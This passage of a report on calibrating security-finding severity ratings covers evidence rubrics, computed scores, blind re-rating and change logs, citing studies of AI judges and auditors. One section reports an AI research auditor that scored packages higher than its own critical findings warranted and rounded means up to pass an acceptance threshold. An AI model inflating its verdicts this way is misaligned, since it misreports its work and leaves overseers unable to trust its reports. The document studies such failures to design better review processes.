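| High (7.5) | As for Medium, and somebody without a login has fetched the file over the internet | The request and the server's reply | The server refuses the same request from outside |
| Critical (9.1) | As for High, and the token lets its holder change all of the data | A test change, or the service's list of the token's permissions | The service rejects changes |

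A quotation used to support a rating has to come from the file, program or service being rated. A sentence from an earlier reviewer's note doesn't count, however confident it sounds. If the quotation contains a leaked token, the rater should mask most of the token, because a ticket that repeats it in full leaks it again.

Any of these questions can be answered "unknown", but "unknown" is not a severity level. If nobody knows whether the file holds a working token, the finding gets no severity score yet. It is listed separately as "plausible but untested", with the range of scores it could still receive, here 0.0 to 9.1. If the token works but nobody has tried to fetch the file from outside, the score is 5.5, with a note that it would rise to 7.5 if the fetch succeeded. An unknown doesn't lower a rating either. Lowering it requires an observation, such as a refused request, rather than a guess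 that the folder is probably private.

Assume that the finder in the invented chain quoted the line of code that writes to the file. The four stages then look like this:

| Stage | Original rating | Evidence quoted | Rating under the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Medium, 50% | A line of code that writes request headers to the file | Plausible but untested, 0.0 to 9.1, 50% |
| Summariser | None | None | No change |
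| Reviewer | High, 80% | The summary | No change |
| Approver | "Critical, confirmed" | The reviewer's rating | No change |

The summariser can still write "exposes tokens", but the status is in a separate field. The reviewer has no evidence to quote for a High rating or for 80%, so the unsupported rise stops at the review. The finder's Medium rating doesn't meet the rubric either, because the finder hadn't seen a token.

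Suppose an engineer then opens the file on a test server, finds a working token for customer records, and confirms that any local account can read the file. The rating becomes 5.5, and confidence rises from 50% to nearly 100%, this time because of what the engineer observed. If the web server refuses to deliver the file to an outside computer, the rating stays at 5.5.

### Why a rule should compute the rating

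A model that fills in a rubric and then chooses the level itself may not follow its own answers. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) saw this in *The Last Human-Written Paper* when they tested an AI that audits research. They planted five errors in each of 23 research packages, which were machine-learning papers split into separate files for claims, code, evidence and history. The auditor, an agent running on Claude, listed its findings with a severity for each, scored six qualities from 1 to 5, and reported an overall grade.

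The auditor caught 95 of the 115 errors. One error in each of the 23 packages was a planted claim in favour of an approach that the package's own history recorded as a dead end. The auditor noticed all 23 of these claims and called 22 of them critical. The rubric prescribes a score of 1 or 2 for such a contradiction, but the auditor gave a 3 or a 4 in those 22 packages. In 17 of the 23 packages, it also rounded its mean score up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold.

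A program that averaged the six scores would not have rounded up. If it had also scored the critical finding 1 instead of the auditor's 4, the mean would have been half a point lower.

High marks are favorable in an audit, so these errors made faulty research look acceptable. In a risk review, a rating that doesn't match the findings could hide a hazard as easily as exaggerate one. Liu and colleagues recommend having models report findings and a program compute the verdict, but they didn't test this.

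A rule that ties the rating to reported findings would leave some problems in place. The auditor missed 18 of the 23 planted experiments that claimed to test a nonexistent claim, and no rule can act on a finding that the model doesn't report. A simple script could catch experiments like these. A rule that counts "critical" findings also still depends on a judgment about which findings are critical, and that judgment can inflate too. The debug-file rubric is less prone to this because most of its questions concern facts, such as whether the server returned the file.

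CVSS calculates scores with a fixed formula, but models that do the arithmetic themselves can get it wrong. Feng and colleagues describe a case where the correct score for a set of metric values was 10.0, but DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Llama model both answered 9.8. DeepSeek-R1 relied on a value it claimed to recall from an official calculator, and Llama invented a weight for Scope. Software that calculates the score from the model's chosen values removes this error. In this case it would also raise the score, so a computed rating is more consistent but not necessarily lower. If a model wrongly decides that Scope has changed, the software will still use that wrong value to calculate the score.

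### Agreement and accuracy

The best recent evidence for computed ratings concerns how often two models agree. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, Ren and Ahn (2026) had two current models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, review 107 sessions between customers and a business-analysis agent in two ways. In the first, each model directly labelled how a session had turned out for the user. In the second, it answered only narrow questions, such as whether the user had repeated a request, and a fixed rule turned the answers into one of four outcomes: smooth, struggled, blocked, or too little to tell.

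The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that two raters would produce by chance:

κ = ( observed agreement − chance agreement ) / ( 1 − chance agreement )

Agreement between the two models, measured by kappa, was 0.63 for the direct labels and 0.81 for the outcomes derived by rule. If both models used the four outcomes about as often as the published counts suggest, they would agree by chance on about 32% of sessions, and the kappas would mean they gave the same verdict on roughly 75% and 87%. The gain was smaller when the models scored the quality of the agent's answers. Differences between the answers, rather than disagreement between the models, accounted for 81% of the variation in scores with direct scoring and 86% with a checklist.

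Part of the improvement comes from how the rule handles short sessions. It assigns "too little to tell" to any session with a single user message and no sign of trouble, and 46 of the 107 sessions received that rating. Counting messages takes no judgment, so the models could hardly disagree about the count. The procedure also admits a question only if the two models' answers to it reach a kappa of 0.60, so it is somewhat circular to then report high agreement. Two of the admitted questions had kappas of 0.599 and 0.596 and passed only after rounding.

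Requiring a minimum level of agreement between raters can also exclude important questions. When Opus and Sonnet checked whether the agent had overclaimed, Opus raised 53 flags and Sonnet raised 15, with a kappa of 0.21, so the researchers removed the question until they had a better definition. A risk team that did the same might drop its hardest and most important questions first.

None of this shows that the agreed verdicts are right. To save money, the researchers first gave the models only the beginning and end of long reports, typically about 6% of the text. In one group of 20 reports, 18 seemed free of contradictions when the models read these excerpts, but only one did when they read the full text. Two models could have agreed perfectly about the excerpts and been wrong about most of the reports. Ren and Ahn acknowledge that agreement doesn't mean correctness, and they name a set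 of human-labelled cases as the next step.

Agreement between models can also far exceed agreement between people. In an astronomy pilot for *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two leading models from different companies gave 67 of 90 items the same label, a kappa of 0.60. Human readers who labelled outcomes had a kappa of only 0.17 with one another. The models' labels matched the expert's about as well as another person's did. According to the paper, the categories were too vague for anyone to apply reliably. It recommends using fewer labels, writing criteria as checkable conditions, and measuring human agreement before grading a judge against the labels. A team could likewise have two security engineers apply the debug-file rubric and compare their ratings before giving it to a model.

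### What a quotation proves

Some evidence supports requiring citations. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tests a procedure that fixes the rubric in advance, makes the model support its scores with evidence from the text, and then adjusts the results to the scale that human raters use. Removing any one of these steps made performance worse. Performance was measured against human scores, which is closer to a test of accuracy than measuring agreement between two models. However, the task was grading text, so it is an inference that citations would also improve severity ratings.

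A model can cite the right evidence but give the wrong reason for its judgment. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges notice that an answer relies on a clause that is no longer in force. When the judges could see both versions of the document and any objection counted, an older Qwen model caught 62% of the faults and an older Gemma model caught 76%. Almost every objection to a faulty answer named the right clause, but when the objection also had to explain that the clause was no longer in force, the rates fell to 33% for Qwen and 24% for Gemma. The models also objected to many of the matching correct answers.

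The lower figures are uncertain because the software that checked the reasons agreed with a human on only 35 of 50 replies. Even so, a team shouldn't accept a quotation as proof that the rater understood it. Software can check that a quoted line exists in the file, which catches inventions like the line numbers in the fabricated SQLite records, but it can't easily check that the line supports the rating. For example, the finder's quotation from the code shows that the program writes request headers to a file, but not that those headers include a working token. The rater should therefore write down how the quotation supports the answer, so that somebody else can dispute the reasoning.

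### Bug reports rewritten around the evidence

Another way to keep claims and evidence apart is to change the report before the model rates it. Feng and colleagues designed a form with separate fields for the component and its authority, who can reach it, the preconditions, the ability the attacker gains, and the effect the test produced. The reporter's claims about further harm are quoted word for word in a field that isn't scored. Another field lists, for each CVSS metric, the facts the report doesn't establish.

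They tried the form on four reports with Claude Opus 5.5, which had a calculator and the CVSS specification, and with the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, which had neither. The clearest result came from the e-mail report described earlier. Opus had inferred an account takeover and scored the flaw 6.1. On the restructured version, it still mentioned a possible takeover but scored the flaw 4.2.

The 4.2 rating is closer to NVD's score than 6.1 was, but further from the one agreed on Huntr. On a code injection flaw, Opus's rating fell from 9.8 to 7.8, below both published scores (9.4 and 9.8). The form lowered some ratings, but the experiment doesn't show that it made them more accurate, because the published scores disagreed on three of the four reports.

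The conversion can introduce its own bias. An earlier version of the e-mail report explicitly said that the reporter had not claimed a takeover, and with that sentence the score dropped to 2.4. The researchers also note that a reporter whose reward depends on severity would know which field to exaggerate.

A strict reading of the evidence can go too far as well. In the report on the file-overwriting flaw, the test had only created a new file, and Haiku gave the flaw 4.0 on that basis. CVSS is supposed to measure what an attacker could do with the flaw, so the score shouldn't be low just because the tester held back from overwriting a file. The debug-file rubric would have the same problem if Critical required somebody to alter customer data, so it also accepts the service's own list of the token's permissions as evidence.

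The form made uncertainty more visible. Haiku marked 10 metrics as undetermined across the four original reports and 26 across the restructured ones. A team still has to decide how to handle undetermined metrics, but it can apply one policy to all of them.

### Rating first and seeing the earlier verdict afterward

Evidence rules limit what a reviewer may write down, but an earlier "High" can still influence how the reviewer reads the evidence. In blind re-rating, the reviewer receives the files and test results without any earlier rating, label or comment. After the reviewer records a rating, the software shows the earlier one. The reviewer may then change the new rating by giving a reason, and the team keeps both ratings.

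This check addresses anchoring and confirmation drift. A warning to ignore the previous rating would be easier to add, but in the anchoring experiments described earlier, such warnings worked for some tasks and failed for others.

Unlike those experiments, *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026) uses a high risk score as the anchor, in a system that looks for illicit cryptocurrency transactions. A model judged 76 sets of evidence twice each, once with a score of 0.10 and once with a score of 0.90, and the evidence was byte-for-byte identical both times. The paper's main finding is that the model's judgments followed the score. This may be reasonable for the transactions whose evidence consisted of anonymous features with no readable meaning, since the model had nothing else to go on. But the model in the working system also followed the score when readable evidence contradicted it. A high score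 produced more alarms than a low one, but the test doesn't show how either compares with giving no score.

In a second experiment in the paper, covering 120 cases, the judge again copied the score it saw. Two fixed rules elsewhere in the system also used the score and carried it into the final decision, so hiding it from the judge alone would have changed little. A rule that computes ratings should therefore take observations as inputs, never an earlier rating.

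In some studies, human raters already score work before seeing a reference. For *AbGen* (2025), experts scored experiment plans written by language models, then saw a reference plan and could adjust their scores for anything they had overlooked. Their agreement was fairly high, with kappas of 0.71 to 0.78, but no group saw the reference first, so the figures don't measure the benefit of delaying it.

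A blind second rating requires another full reading of the evidence. At 20 minutes per finding, 100 findings take a person about 33 hours. A team could save most of this time by re-rating only a random sample and the findings that would trigger expensive action. It should give the second reviewer the earlier reviewer's observations and withhold only the verdict, since a reviewer who isn't told, for example, that somebody opened the file may waste time or miss the best evidence.

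### A log for every change

A change log records why a rating moved. Each entry names either new evidence or an error that the reviewer has corrected. For the debug file, two entries might read:

| Change | Reason | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 to 7.5 | New evidence: an engineer fetched the file without logging in | The saved request and reply |
| 7.5 to 5.5 | Corrected error: the request came from inside the company's network | The server's address log |

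An overlooked line of code or a newly worked-out consequence would also qualify, but a restatement would not. The log mainly guards against confirmation drift, but it also makes double counting easier to spot. If three entries cite the same GitHub repository, the reader can see that they rest on one source.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) recommends a similar record for groups of AI judges, including the raw responses and every intermediate vote. Ren and Ahn listed seven corrections to their own evaluation, with the old and new results. One corrected an error that a score alone would not have shown. A keyword search for users who asked for a human returned 87% false hits, because the Chinese word for "human" in that context is also the first half of the word for "artificial intelligence".

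Neither source compares reviews with a log to reviews without one, so the claim that logs reduce drift lacks a direct test. A team could test it by running a repeat-review test with and without a log. Each entry takes a person a few minutes. A language model can produce a plausible entry in seconds, which is a weakness because it can do so even when the reason it gives is false. Somebody should check a sample of entries against their cited sources.

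The log has to apply to decreases as well. If reviewers need a reason to lower a rating but not to raise it, the result approaches the rule that counts only increases, which added 0.56 points on the second pass in the earlier example. Requiring evidence only for increases would push ratings down by the same amount. This argument for treating both directions equally is based on arithmetic, not experiments. The risk of equal treatment is that a mistaken reviewer can remove a real hazard from the queue. Blind re-rating of some lowered findings would show how often that happens.

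### Keeping reference cases out of the prompt

Reviewers, models and instructions change over time, and a team can't tell from a log that the new rater is harsher than the old one. It can detect such changes with a fixed set of reference cases. The team agrees on ratings for, say, 40 findings, including some false ones, and re-rates them with every new model version or prompt. Because the cases stay the same, a rise of half a point in the average means the rater has changed. In the essay audit described earlier, 20 essays were enough to detect most of the shifts between model versions.

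Putting these cases into the prompt as examples may change how the model rates other cases. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) began the study reported in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* after they added one example of a 4-point answer to a judge's prompt and the scores of unrelated answers changed. They then tested five judges, all older than the leading models of late 2026, on a scale of 1 to 5. Attaching a reference answer with a score of 5 changed between 35% and 49% of the scores, depending on the judge and the dataset. Listing the levels from 5 to 1 instead of from 1 to 5 changed 20% to 46%.

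A score can change without getting worse, and earlier work cited by Li and colleagues found that reference answers improve accuracy. But if a team edits its examples halfway through a series of reviews, it can no longer compare the ratings from before and after the edit. The team should keep the rubric's wording, its order and any examples fixed, and withhold the test cases from the model.

Reference cases are expensive to set up because experts have to decide the ratings. Published flaws are poor candidates because a model may have learned their scores in training. Private cases avoid this problem, but a team that keeps tuning its prompt on them will eventually get good results on those 40 findings and possibly not on others.

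### Running the attack

The most direct check is to test the claim itself. In May 2026, GitHub tightened the rules for outsiders who report flaws in its platform. A report must now include a working proof of concept that shows the attack succeeds and does real harm. GitHub considers a report incomplete if the researcher writes "this could lead to…" without showing that it does. Researchers may use AI, but they must verify its output before submitting it.

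This rule addresses a common cause of high first ratings, which is treating possible harm as demonstrated harm. It also supplies new evidence. However, a proof of concept helps only if the recipient runs it, since the fabricated SQLite records also came with attack code.

A follow-up by GitHub (2026) changed the incentives from 27 July. Researchers without a sufficient record on the reporting platform may submit up to four reports at first, and each severity level now has a fixed payment:

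| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Fixed payments leave less to negotiate within a level, but they still reward exaggeration. Moving a flaw from Medium to High raises the payment by $3,000 for a member of the public and $12,500 for an invited researcher. The requirement for proof has to be enforced despite that incentive.

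GitHub's two posts contain no results, so the effect of the rule is unknown. The nearest comparison is curl, which instead stopped paying for vulnerability reports. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* reports that the number and quality of submissions to curl then rose, and that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities exceeded its 2024 level. Better AI tools arrived in the same months and may explain some of that improvement.

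Writing a working attack can take far longer than noticing a flaw, and the resulting code is dangerous if it leaks. Testing a flaw on a live system may also cause the damage the report warns about. GitHub requires proof despite these problems, partly because unproved reports create delays for everyone else. Shubham Shah, an experienced researcher, told Help Net Security that organisations now take much longer to review legitimate reports, and that he may stop sending some of them his best work.

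A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being real, and the team's tests reproduce 80% of real flaws and no false ones. If the test fails, the chance that the flaw is real falls to

0.5 × 0.2 / ( 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 ) ≈ 17%

This is a good reason to lower the finding's priority but not to record it as false.

### True warnings that nobody can prove yet

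The main objection to all these rules is that they can suppress a true warning. An engineer may have good reason to suspect that the debug file exposes customers but lack access to the server needed to prove it. If a team receives 200 unproved findings a year and 5% are serious, closing every unproved finding would discard about ten real hazards a year, probably without anyone noticing.

The "plausible but untested" category is meant to prevent this. Each entry records the probability that the finding is real, the range of scores it could receive, the next test, and the name of the person responsible for it. The category keeps undemonstrated findings from being placed at the bottom of the severity scale, as under the older Claude Security criteria, or at the top, as under NVD's worst-case policy.

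A team can also leave the severity field empty and still act before it has proof, because the action threshold described earlier depends on the probability of harm. Feng and colleagues suggest a related rule for CVSS tools. When a metric is unresolved, the tool reports the alternatives, and it sends a possible High or Critical rating to a person if that rating depends on missing information, a change of Scope or a chain of further consequences.

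The category can also help decide which findings to test first. If two suspected flaws would do equal harm, a ten-minute test of one that is 10% likely to be real comes before a two-day test of one that is 40% likely. The first test finds an average of 0.6 real flaws per hour of work, and the second, which takes 16 hours, finds 0.025. Sorting by severity alone would miss this difference, as would requiring proof before anyone investigates.

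Some warnings can't be tested, either because the test would be unacceptable, such as crashing a hospital's equipment to learn whether an attacker could, or because the failure needs a rare combination of conditions that a laboratory can't reproduce. These warnings could stay untested for years. The team then has to accept weaker evidence, such as similar incidents elsewhere or a code analysis that rules possible routes to a failure in or out. The rubric should state in advance which kinds of evidence count. The team still has to use judgment to interpret this evidence, which reintroduces the usual errors of judgment.

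The category also fails if the team doesn't work through its entries. If 50 entries arrive each week and the team tests 10, the backlog reaches 400 after ten weeks, and a true warning at the bottom goes untested, just as it would if the team had closed it. More reviewers or a quick first test for every entry would help, but a review date alone would only add to the queue.

Finally, reviewers can inflate the probability instead of the rating. A reviewer who isn't allowed to write "High" can still turn a 10% suspicion into a 30% one by rewording it, and if the threshold is low enough, this has the same practical effect as a "High" rating. The log and blind re-rating should therefore cover the probability too. The team can also test a random sample from the category. If it tests 50 entries with a stated probability of 10%, about five should prove real. If only one does, the stated probabilities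 are probably too high, and if 15 do, the team has been leaving real hazards in the queue.
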